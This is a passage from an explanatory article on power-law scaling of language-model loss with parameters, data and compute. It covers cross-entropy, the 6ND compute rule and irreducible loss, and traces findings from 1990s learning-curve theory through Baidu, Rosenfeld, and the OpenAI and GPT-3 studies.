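# Power-law scaling of language model loss with parameters, data and compute

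## What test loss measures and how to read a power law

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. For a language model, the error is the test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The resources are the number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. As developers increase all three, test loss falls along a smooth curve that a power law fits well over many orders of magnitude. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) described this pattern in experiments at OpenAI, where some trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

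*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that a lab can usually train its largest model only once. The lab therefore trains small models first, fits a curve to their losses and extrapolates to the largest model.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. At each position in the text, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to the token that actually comes next.

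Cross-entropy loss scores each of these predictions as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. Suppose the text "The cat" continues "sat on the", and the model gives a probability of 1/8 to "sat", then 1/2 to "on", then 1/4 to "the". The three losses are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.39. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

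Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, which is 4 in this example. On average, the model did as well as one that had narrowed each choice down to four equally likely tokens. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the general formulas for a text of n tokens:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = exp(L)

Because of the logarithm, the loss rises sharply when a model gives the correct token a very low probability. If the model had given "sat" a probability of one in a thousand, with the other two predictions unchanged, the average loss would have been 3.0 and the perplexity 20. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, which is roughly where training starts.

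Researchers compute test loss over a very large sample, which is part of why the curves look so smooth. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens for testing. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used the smoothed training loss, which is a valid estimate of test loss as long as no text is repeated during training, because the model then predicts each token before training on it. In either case, the loss depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so some studies report bits per byte.

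### Parameters, tokens and the 6ND rule

The usual symbols are N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

The parameter count N depends on whether it includes the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers that the network can process. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out because the trends looked cleaner without them, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted everything. The choice matters a lot for small models but barely matters for large ones. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to the shapes of Hoffmann's models. By that formula, embeddings roughly double the parameter count of a model with 10 million other parameters, but add only about 1% to one with 10 billion.

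Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the parameter count. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so any given token leaves most of the parameters unused. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) define N as the active parameters only and D as the number of tokens processed, so a second pass over the same text adds to D.

Training compute C can be estimated from the number of parameters N and training tokens D with a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND. Most of the arithmetic in a transformer, the network design behind most large language models, is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size.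 One gives the gradient for the layer's own parameters, which the training algorithm uses to update them. The other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the calculation for the previous layer needs. These add 4 operations, for a total of 6 per parameter per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, applies the same count to every part of the network.

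Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

The 6ND rule is approximate. The first layer has no layer before it, so it can skip one of the backward multiplications, as Epoch AI, a research group, notes. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in its context, requires extra operations that do not depend on N. How To Scale Your Model estimates that these outnumber the rest only when the context is more than eight times as long as the model is wide, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. Hoffmann and colleagues did the full count for six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. An error of 10% is barely visible on a curve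 that covers many powers of ten in compute.

### Irreducible and reducible loss

No model can bring the loss down to zero, because people's writing isn't fully predictable. Suppose that after a certain phrase half of all writers put "tea" and half put "coffee". The best possible prediction gives each word a probability of one half, and its average loss is 0.69 nats. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.92 nats. Better training could lower that to 0.69, but no further.

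Information theory has names for the two parts. The unavoidable part is the entropy of the text, and the rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the same split: even an all-knowing predictor has a positive loss, and the reducible error comes from having finite data and a finite model. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, connected this to the fitted curves. They wrote the loss as a constant plus a power law:

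L = E + kX^(−a)

Here X is whichever resource varies (N, D or C), k sets the scale, and a is the exponent. E is the irreducible loss and kX^(−a) is the reducible loss, which they interpret as estimates of the entropy and the KL divergence, respectively. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. If some mismatch remained even then, E would include the loss it causes as well as the entropy.

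Nobody has measured E for natural language directly, so every estimate is an extrapolation. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for text even from the largest language models of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated 1.69 nats per token for their data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates 0.593 bits per byte from the losses of publicly released models on its own test text, with short contexts. The lowest loss among those models was 0.638 bits per byte, reached by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. If the extrapolation is right, about 7% of that model's loss was reducible.

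E also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Someone who varies N while keeping D at 10 billion tokens will see the loss level off above the entropy of the text, because no increase in N makes up for the missing data. A joint form, which is a single formula with a separate term for each resource, can avoid this problem. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes Hoffmann's joint form as arguably the most popular choice for fitting scaling laws.

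### Reading an exponent

Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log k − a log X

which is a straight line with slope −a. So on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible loss of a power law is straight. The whole loss is not. It starts out steep and flattens towards the level of E.

The straight line means that multiplying X by a given factor removes the same fraction of the reducible loss anywhere on the curve. On an exponential curve, each fixed addition to X removes the same fraction. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) compared power-law and exponential fits, each with a constant, for small transformers trained on web text. The power law's mean squared error was about 50 times smaller than the best exponential's when they varied D, and about 11 times smaller when they varied N.

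Doubling X multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−a). Turned around, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much X, as Zhao and Ren derive. The exponents for language are small, and that makes the second number large:

| Exponent | Doubling X multiplies the loss by | Ten times X multiplies it by | Increase in X needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.89 | about 1,000,000 times |
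| 0.076 | 0.95 | 0.84 | about 9,100 times |
| 0.154 | 0.90 | 0.70 | about 90 times |
| 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.46 | about 8 times |

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the first two exponents, for compute and for parameters, without an additive constant, so "the loss" in those two rows is the whole loss. For example, doubling N reduces a model's loss from 3.0 nats to 2.85, which reduces its perplexity from 20 to about 17.

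Small gains in loss can still be useful after the curve flattens. Henighan and colleagues took image models whose loss was close to its floor and retrained them to classify pictures, and classification kept improving with model size.

### Why published exponents look so different

The exponents of 0.05 and 0.154 in the table describe how the loss of language models falls with compute. Taken at face value, they imply very different amounts of compute to halve the loss. Much of the difference comes from leaving out the constant.

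Suppose someone fits a pure power law to the whole loss. Near any point on the curve, the exponent they find is the slope of log L against log X with the sign reversed. That slope is (X/L) × dL/dX, and differentiating L = E + kX^(−a) gives dL/dX = −akX^(−a−1). Putting the two together:

apparent exponent = a × kX^(−a) / L = a × (L − E)/L

The apparent exponent is the true exponent times the fraction of the loss that is still reducible. When the irreducible loss E is above zero, the apparent exponent is always smaller than the true one, and it shrinks as models improve.

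For example, suppose E = 1.69 and the true exponent is 0.154, which is about what Hoffmann's fit implies for compute. At a loss of 2.5, the reducible share is 0.81/2.5, or 32%, and the apparent exponent is about 0.05. At a loss of 1.94, the apparent exponent is about 0.02, even though the law is the same. Reducing the loss from 2.5 to 1.94 takes roughly 2,000 times as much compute. A straight line fitted to the total loss around 2.5 on log-log axes would have predicted a loss of 1.71 with that much compute.

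Pearce and Song tested this on the two best-known studies. Hoffmann's coefficients imply a compute exponent of 0.155 with a constant, while Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057 without one for their ordinary training runs. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left embeddings out of the count as Kaplan did, and fitted a power law with no constant. They got an exponent of 0.066, close to Kaplan's, so the two studies are roughly consistent, although the small models and missing embeddings account for part of the gap. Pearce and Song recommend that future studies always include a constant.

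The effect also appears with real models. Barkeshli and colleagues took six models from Pythia, a public family of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens, and fitted loss against N with and without the constant. Leaving it out nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. Henighan and colleagues list an exponent of 0.070 for text in the same table as exponents of 0.13 to 0.24 for images. The image fits include a constant but the text fit doesn't, and Barkeshli and colleagues expect that this lowered the text exponent too. The table is therefore poor evidence that text scales more slowly than images.

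Including the constant E creates another problem, because E must be estimated in the same fit as the exponent. An error of 0.05 nats in E changes the reducible loss by 6% when the loss is 2.5 and by 20% when it is 1.94, so errors in E matter most for the best models. An exponent means little without knowing whether the fit included a constant, what value the constant took, and what range of models was fitted.

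Several kinds of evidence bear on whether real models follow such a formula. The earliest studies trained modest networks on growing amounts of data and plotted the error. Planned sweeps vary N, D or C over many runs, sometimes hundreds, and give the cleanest exponents, but only for one lab's methods and range of sizes. Re-analyses of published fits and comparisons between labs show how much the numbers depend on statistical choices, tokenizers and training data. A forecast that a lab makes before a large run is a harder test than any fit afterwards. Released frontier models extend the range, but they differ in many ways besides scale. Other researchers have checked unfamiliar kinds of text, many languages and individual tokens, where the smooth trend in average loss might not hold, and theorists have tried to derive the exponents from the structure of the data.

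## Learning-curve experiments before 2020

A learning curve plots a model's error on new examples against the size of its training set. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the theory back to at least 1965. By the early 1990s theorists had derived specific exponents for these curves, mostly 0.5 or 1. Researchers later measured exponents below 0.1 for language models.

### What theory predicted

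Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, worked out how fast the probability of a wrong decision falls as the number of training examples D grows. The answer depends on whether the training labels contain noise and on what kind of machine learns from them:

| Training labels | Learner | Error when D is large |
|---|---|---|
| Free of noise | Only one parameter setting is correct | a/D |
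| Free of noise | A whole region of settings is correct | a/D² |
| Noisy | Gives a definite answer | a/√D |
| Noisy | Answers at random, with learned probabilities | c + a/D |

A language model outputs probabilities and learns from text that is partly unpredictable, so the last row is the closest match. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, derived the version for cross-entropy. If some setting of the model's N parameters reproduces the true probabilities exactly, then for large D

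L = E + N/(2D)

where E is the entropy of the correct answers. With 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, the model should end up 0.05 nats above the entropy, and another 10,000 examples should halve that gap. The formula covers any mathematically regular model, whatever its architecture.

In the mid-1990s, Müller, Finke and colleagues tested the theory that loss falls linearly with 1/D, where D is the number of training examples. Their paper, *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, used networks with up to 256 parameters and training sets of up to 32,768 examples. One network generated the labels and another of the same shape learned from them, so the learner could in principle match the first network exactly. For a network with 108 parameters, the theory predicts a slope of 54 when loss is plotted against 1/D, and they measured 57. The match held only for large D. With fewer examples,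 the loss fell faster than 1/D, and Müller and colleagues expected this faster decline in almost all practical problems.

Language model loss falls much more slowly with data than this theory predicts. The theory assumes a fixed model that can represent the true distribution and has far more examples than parameters, whereas developers enlarge their language models as the data grows. Amari and Murata's formula implies that doubling the parameters every time the data doubled would never improve the loss.

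Exponents from real data were already somewhat lower. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s. They found exponents between 0.5 and 1, with smaller ones for harder tasks. To estimate the constant that test error approaches as the training set grows, they assumed that training error rises towards the same value at the same rate. The sum of the two errors is then twice the constant, and the difference is a pure power law. From runs on at most 12,000 images, they predicted that a new network would have less than half the error of an older one at 60,000 images. They then trained the new network for three weeks, and the result agreed well with the prediction. The method needs a gap between training and test error, so it doesn't carry over easily to language models that see each piece of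 text only once.

### A billion words

Language researchers around 2000 mostly used training sets of a million words or less. Banko and Brill (2001), at Microsoft Research, used up to a billion in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label the training data by hand. Banko and Brill trained four simple learning algorithms on growing samples of text and tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal.

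Banko and Brill found that average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words kept rising up to a billion words of training text. They called the curves "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in text added a roughly constant number of percentage points. This isn't a power law, and it can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Their figures for two of the word pairs give a rough idea of the exponent. As the data grew from a million to a billion words, the error rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18% to 9.8% for "among" and "between". If a power law connects these endpoints, which two points can't establish, the exponents are about 0.16 and 0.09, well below anything in the table above.

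In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill sorted the errors that one algorithm still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that was absent from the training data, so more text might help. In 42%, the few nearby words that the algorithm used didn't settle the answer, so more text would not help. One example was "It's like you're king of the hill", which a human reader has no trouble with. A model that uses more of the context can therefore reduce some of the error that looks irreducible for another model.

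### Baidu's curves for four tasks

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The work took about 50 years of GPU time at Baidu Research.

For each task, they shuffled a large training set and took subsets, or shards, that roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on) over two to three orders of magnitude. They removed weight decay and similar techniques that limit how closely a model can fit its data. On the smallest shard, they searched for the model size with the lowest validation loss. For each larger shard, they trained models in a range of sizes based on the previous shard's best size, and kept the best. In most cases they also searched over batch sizes and learning rates. They used the same validation set for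 all the models for a task.

They started with German-to-English translation, where they could compare a fixed model with the best model at each size. The error of two fixed models, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of 0.360 and 0.300. The constant is the error that remains when the model runs out of capacity. For the best model at each size, they fitted a power law without a constant and got an exponent of about 0.128, which therefore isn't directly comparable with the other two.

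The other tasks gave these exponents for the best model at each size:

| Task | Error measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | Cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Language modelling, characters | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.30 |
| Image classification | Wrong first guess | 0.309 |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | 0.350 |
| Image classification | Correct answer not among five guesses | 0.488 |

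Hestness and colleagues give a range of 0.07 to 0.35 for their exponents, but the exponent in the last row falls outside it. That row comes from the same image models as the two above it, so the differences among the three show how much the exponent depends on the error measure.

The word models were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words. Hestness and colleagues trained them on between 0.1% and 40% of the Billion Word Dataset, with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words. Their more precise figure for the exponent is 0.0656, which means that ten times as much text lowers the loss by 14%, and halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much text.

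Baidu's results are good evidence for a smooth, regular curve but weaker evidence for a pure power law, because the loss fell by only about a third over a 400-fold range of data. Suppose a model's loss falls from 6 nats to 4 over the same range, and the irreducible loss is 2. The reducible loss halves, which gives a true exponent of 0.116. On log-log axes, the total loss would still stay within about 1.5% of a straight line through its endpoints, with an exponent of 0.068, close to Baidu's figure.

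The tuning also favoured a power-law fit, because Hestness and colleagues searched harder for good settings where the loss deviated from the trend. The word models' loss began to drift above the trend at 10% of the dataset, and the character models' at 2%. The researchers took this as a sign of poor settings, and searching further usually closed much of the gap. The extra search was reasonable, since large models are harder to train and a better search can only lower the best loss found.

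### Three regions, and whether architecture changes the slope

Hestness and colleagues divide a typical learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has very little data and does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers stayed there until they had about 25 images per class, with a cross-entropy near 6.9 nats, the loss from a uniform guess over 1,000 classes. In the second, the power-law region, the loss falls predictably as data is added. In the third, the curve flattens as it approaches the irreducible error, which includes error from mislabelled examples as well as true randomness. They saw this last region only in toy problems, so their data could not show where language modelling would level off.

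They also claim that a better architecture or training algorithm shifts the curve down without changing its slope. Word models with four layers had about 1.5% higher loss than those with two, but improved at the same rate with more data. Switching the character models to a different training algorithm, Adam, lowered their loss by about 5% and moved the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. Two quite different speech recognizers had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. If this holds generally, researchers can save compute by comparing designs on small datasets and expect the same ranking on large ones.

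The evidence for this claim is narrow. All the language models were recurrent networks rather than transformers. The paper's text puts the exponents for the two types of word model within 1% of 0.0656, but its summary table lists 0.066 and 0.070. In Banko and Brill's earlier experiments, the simplest algorithm, which memorized neighbouring words, went from among the best with a million words to the worst with a billion. Their algorithms differed much more than Baidu's networks did, so the claim may hold for closely related designs but fail for others. Viering and Loog, reviewing the wider field, describe learners whose curves cross and some that get worse with more data, and conclude that no single formula fits them all.

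In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), three of the Baidu researchers, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, later used the curves to project what language models would need to reach targets that experts considered desirable. They estimated that word models would need 100 times as much text and about 23 billion parameters, and that character models would need 971 times as much text. They probably underestimated the data needed, because they used power laws without a constant even though both targets were close to estimated lower bounds on the entropy of English.

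### A formula for model size and data size together

The speech experiments had already shown that model size and data size interact. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues had no formula for where a given model would level off.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, looked for a formula that predicts a model's error from both its size and the amount of training data. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data from six image datasets and three text datasets. For the largest text dataset, WikiText-103, which has 100 million words from Wikipedia, they started with a transformer of 41 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. They divided its parameters by four up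 to six times and halved the data up to five times, which gave 42 combinations. Unlike the Baidu team, they kept the learning rate and other settings fixed, so that anyone predicting a large model's error would also know exactly how to train it.

With the data fixed, larger models improved along an approximate power law and then levelled off at a point that depended on the amount of data. The same happened the other way round. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore looked for a function that would meet five conditions:

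- The error equals the guessing level when either the model or the dataset shrinks to nothing.
- With D fixed, the error falls as a power of N towards a floor.
- With N fixed, it falls as a power of D towards a floor.
- Some irreducible error remains however large both become.
- The function is smooth and never rises as N or D grows.

Adding two power laws and a constant meets all but the first:

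s = aD^(−α) + bN^(−β) + c

This is the first additive joint form, and Hoffmann and colleagues later used the same three terms for language models. To meet the remaining condition, Rosenfeld and colleagues put s inside another function:

error = G × s/√(s² + η²)

Here G is the error from guessing, and η sets where the model begins to do better than guessing. When s is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to G. When s is much smaller, the error is proportional to s. They chose this outer function for convenience and did not claim the formula was the true law.

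For the three text datasets, the fitted exponents were 0.74 to 1.01 for data and 0.22 to 0.56 for parameters. The data exponents are more than ten times Baidu's 0.066 for word models. The constant explains some of the difference, and the outer function and fixed training settings may explain more. The two studies found the same general curve shape but different exponents for language.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, extrapolation. They fitted the function only to models with at most 1/16 of the full parameter count and at most 1/8 of the data, then predicted the error of the larger combinations. On WikiText-103, the predictions were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the average was 4.5% and the standard deviation 4.7%. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the averages, so the standard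 deviations are needed to judge accuracy. The WikiText-103 test used 15 small runs to fit the function's six free parameters and only six larger runs to check its predictions. Extrapolation worked badly on some of the smaller image datasets, where the small models were still close to guessing and their errors showed little about the slope.

The fixed settings are also a weakness. Viering and Loog recommend retuning at every training-set size because the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data. Otherwise, part of a measured slope may come from settings that suit some sizes better than others.

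Neither study measured how loss falls with compute. Compute was a practical limit for Hestness and colleagues, whose largest models often ran out of GPU memory and whose longest runs took six weeks. Rosenfeld and colleagues noted that training compute grows with N × D for a fixed number of passes over the data. They used their formula to work out which combination of N and D would reach a given error with the least compute, but didn't train models to check the result.

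Their experiments were also tiny by later standards. Chinchilla has about 1,700 times as many parameters as their largest text model and trained on roughly 14,000 times as much text. A fit at the smaller scale can't rule out a bend in the curve between the two. In his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld credits OpenAI's later experiments with finding very similar results for language models at a much larger scale.

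## The 2020 OpenAI sweeps over model size, data and compute

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues extended the earlier learning-curve work to much larger transformers and measured how loss falls with training compute. Their largest model had nearly 40 times as many parameters as Rosenfeld's largest text model.

### The training runs

The training text was WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As a rough quality filter, the researchers kept only links that had earned at least three points from other users. That left 20.3 million documents, or 22.9 billion tokens.

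The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Most models had a context of up to 1,024 tokens. A standard run took 250,000 steps, each updating the parameters once on a batch of 524,288 tokens. The run processed 131 billion tokens in total, so a model with the full dataset went through it nearly six times. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the final loss by roughly 0.02 nats.

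### Three laws for three resources

Each law describes the loss when one resource is scarce and the other two are plentiful:

| Scarce resource | Fitted law | Conditions | Range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Full dataset, training until the loss had almost stopped falling | Six orders of magnitude |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | Large model, training stopped once test loss no longer fell | Just over two |
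| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | Best model size for each budget, ample data, small batches | Eight |

Compute here is in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The first law predicts a loss of about 4.0 nats for a model with a million parameters and about 2.4 nats for a model with a billion.

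The data law has the least evidence behind it. Over the ranges in the table, loss falls by 60% or more under the parameter and compute laws, but by only 35% under the data law, which covers two orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues measured the data trend with a single 36-layer network of about 700 million parameters. According to their parameter law, a network of that size can't get below about 2.4 nats, however much text it is trained on. The data law reaches 2.4 nats at around 5 billion tokens, so beyond that point the network's size would have kept the loss above the data law's prediction. This is probably why the law covers a shorter range than the datasets do.

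None of the three formulas includes an irreducible loss. The researchers knew the curves had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data. Power laws fitted the data clearly better than alternatives such as a logarithm.

### Choices that straightened the lines

When Kaplan and colleagues counted all parameters, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on the total. Networks of different depths fell on one line once embeddings were excluded, apart from those with a single layer or extreme proportions. Embeddings can make up most of a small network's parameters. For example, a network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million non-embedding parameters and 6.6 million in its embeddings.

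The compute trend needed a correction for batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters, so the model needs fewer steps. Above a critical batch size, though, the extra tokens improve the estimate very little and most of the added compute is wasted. From measurements on two models, the researchers found that this critical size grows as the loss falls:

critical batch size = 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens

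That is about 39,000 tokens at a loss of 6 nats and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. Most runs used 524,288 tokens throughout, which is far too many for a weak model. The researchers therefore estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch:

corrected compute = C / (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

The correction divides the compute by about 14 at a loss of 6 nats, but only by 1.5 at a loss of 3. Because the reduction is larger at higher losses, the fitted line becomes shallower and its exponent falls from 0.057 to 0.050. The researchers recommended the corrected law for predictions, although nobody had carried out the training runs it describes.

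The fits also exclude one-layer models. The compute curve has a bump near 10^-5 PF-days, where two-layer models overtake one-layer models. With the paper's standard proportions, the 768-parameter model has one layer, so the fitted range starts somewhat higher than the full range of models. The parameter fit also excludes the largest models, whose training had not fully converged. According to the paper, including all these models would have changed the fitted constants only marginally.

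These choices are reasonable, and the paper discloses them. But the researchers preferred their definition of N partly because it gave cleaner lines, so their straightness is slightly weaker evidence for a power law than it looks.

### Model shape and recurrent networks

The shape of the network had little effect on the loss when the number of parameters was fixed. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and also changed the number of attention heads and the size of the feed-forward layers, but the loss varied by only a few percent. A network with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers.

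The curve is so shallow, however, that reducing the loss by 3% takes almost 50% more parameters under the parameter law. Shape has little effect compared with a thousandfold increase in size, but it might still matter to a developer choosing between two designs of the same size.

The researchers suggested that depth would matter little if a deep transformer behaved like an ensemble of shallower networks, whose outputs are combined. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu later found similar behavior, with transformer layers reducing error mainly by averaging, as an ensemble does.

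They also trained recurrent networks called LSTMs on the same text. The LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens near the start of the context but did worse on later ones. Transformers that reuse the same parameters in several layers did slightly better than ordinary ones at the same parameter count but slightly worse at the same compute. Architecture therefore matters more than the results on width and depth alone suggest. The paper gives no separate exponent for LSTMs, so it doesn't settle whether Hestness and colleagues were right that a better architecture lowers the loss curve without changing its slope.

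### How loss falls during a run

Another formula describes the loss partway through training, when data is plentiful:

L(N,S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, corrected to the number the run would have needed with a very large batch. The first term is the loss the model would eventually reach, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. For a model with 100 million parameters, the first term is 2.80 nats, and the second is about 0.31 nats after 10,000 corrected steps and 0.05 after 100,000.

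The second term doesn't depend on N, so models of all sizes approach their final loss along the same curve. A researcher can therefore fit the formula to the early part of a run and roughly estimate the loss it will reach. The formula works badly very early in training, and Kaplan and colleagues left the first 3,000 steps out of the fit. They called the fits imperfect but compelling for such a simple equation.

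The formula can also be used to check the compute law. Training compute is 6 × N × batch size × steps. To reach a lower loss L efficiently, N has to grow as L^(−1/0.077), the batch size as L^(−1/0.21) and the number of steps as L^(−1/0.76). The exponents are about −13.0, −4.8 and −1.3, which add up to −19.1, so compute grows as L^(−19.1). Loss therefore falls as compute to the power −1/19.1, or −0.052, compared with −0.050 from the direct fit. The agreement is a useful check on the algebra and the fits, but both numbers come largely from the same runs.

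Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the way to reach a given loss with the least compute is to train a larger model and stop when its loss is still about 10% above the value it would reach at convergence. They estimated that this takes 65% less compute than training a smaller model to within 2% of its converged loss.

### Where the compute and data laws contradict each other

The compute law and the data law can't both hold indefinitely. In the OpenAI fits, ten times as much compute called for a model about five times as large but only about twice as much text. An appendix to the paper gives the number of tokens in an efficient run, with C in PF-days, as

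D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27

Putting this into the data law gives the lowest loss that so much text should allow:

L = 2.12 × C^(−0.026)

This should be a floor for the efficient run. The data law describes a large model that goes over its text as many times as helps, while the efficient run sees each token only once. Yet the compute law, written the same way, is

L = 2.66 × C^(−0.050)

The predicted loss for compute-efficient training starts above the floor set by the amount of training data, but it falls about twice as fast as that floor, so it must eventually drop below it. The two cross at roughly 10^4 PF-days, where the loss is about 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this point corresponds to about 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens.

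They warned that these values could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. For example, the paper's main text gives a slightly different formula for the tokens, 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26, which moves the crossing to about 10^5 PF-days and 1.5 nats. The lines meet at a narrow angle, so a twofold difference in the data moves the crossing about tenfold in compute.

For Kaplan and colleagues, the obvious reading of the crossing was that at least one law breaks down there or earlier. They also speculated that it marks the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token. The loss should then level off at or above that value.

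Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated the irreducible loss at 1.69, which supports the second reading only weakly because they used different text and a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, and both of these change the loss per token. Pearce and Song also list a corrected fit to the Hoffmann data that puts the constant at 1.82.

The researchers acknowledged other weaknesses. They had no theory to explain the laws, so they couldn't predict where the laws would fail. They had little confidence in their predictions of the critical batch size at losses far outside the range they had measured. Their joint fits to model size and data were poor for the smallest dataset, where one pass took only 40 steps. They also suspected that short runs might benefit from higher learning rates, but they hadn't tried this.

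### GPT-3 and the search for a constant

A few months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller models going down to 125 million. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages. Training the largest took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. To extend the scaling plot to smaller models, the researchers added six more, the smallest with 100,000 parameters.

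The best loss for each amount of compute continued along a power law for two more orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues write that it departed from the power law only slightly, if at all, but elsewhere they say that a slight bend is perhaps visible. The fitted exponent was 0.048, close to the earlier 0.050. The comparison is fair with respect to batch size, because they chose batch sizes from measurements of gradient noise and started each run with small batches.

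GPT-3 is stronger evidence than another fit over the original range, because the earlier trend was fitted before the large models were trained. However, it doesn't test the contradiction, because its compute was only a little over a third of the estimated crossing point, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. A slight bend at that scale could come from the approach to a floor, an irreducible loss or imperfect training.

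DeepMind found a less regular trend than OpenAI had. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on its Gopher model, plots loss on several collections of text against the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. The points fall roughly on a straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but the much larger Gopher departs noticeably from that line on many of the collections. The paper leaves open whether Gopher had too little training or the trend itself bends.

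Henighan and colleagues added an irreducible loss to these laws. For language, they reused GPT-3's results but could not estimate this loss from them. They warned against reading too much into deviations from the trend with model size, because the largest language models had not been trained to convergence.

Henighan and colleagues also returned to the contradiction by plotting GPT-3's training curves against an estimate of the data law, allowing a 2% error for the different text and longer context. As models grew, their curves came closer to the data law, which means that one pass over the text achieved more of what repeated passes could. They hypothesized that the compute curve would eventually bend and merge with the data law, at which point training on the same text twice would bring no benefit. They considered this plausible but left it for others to test.

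### What later work changed

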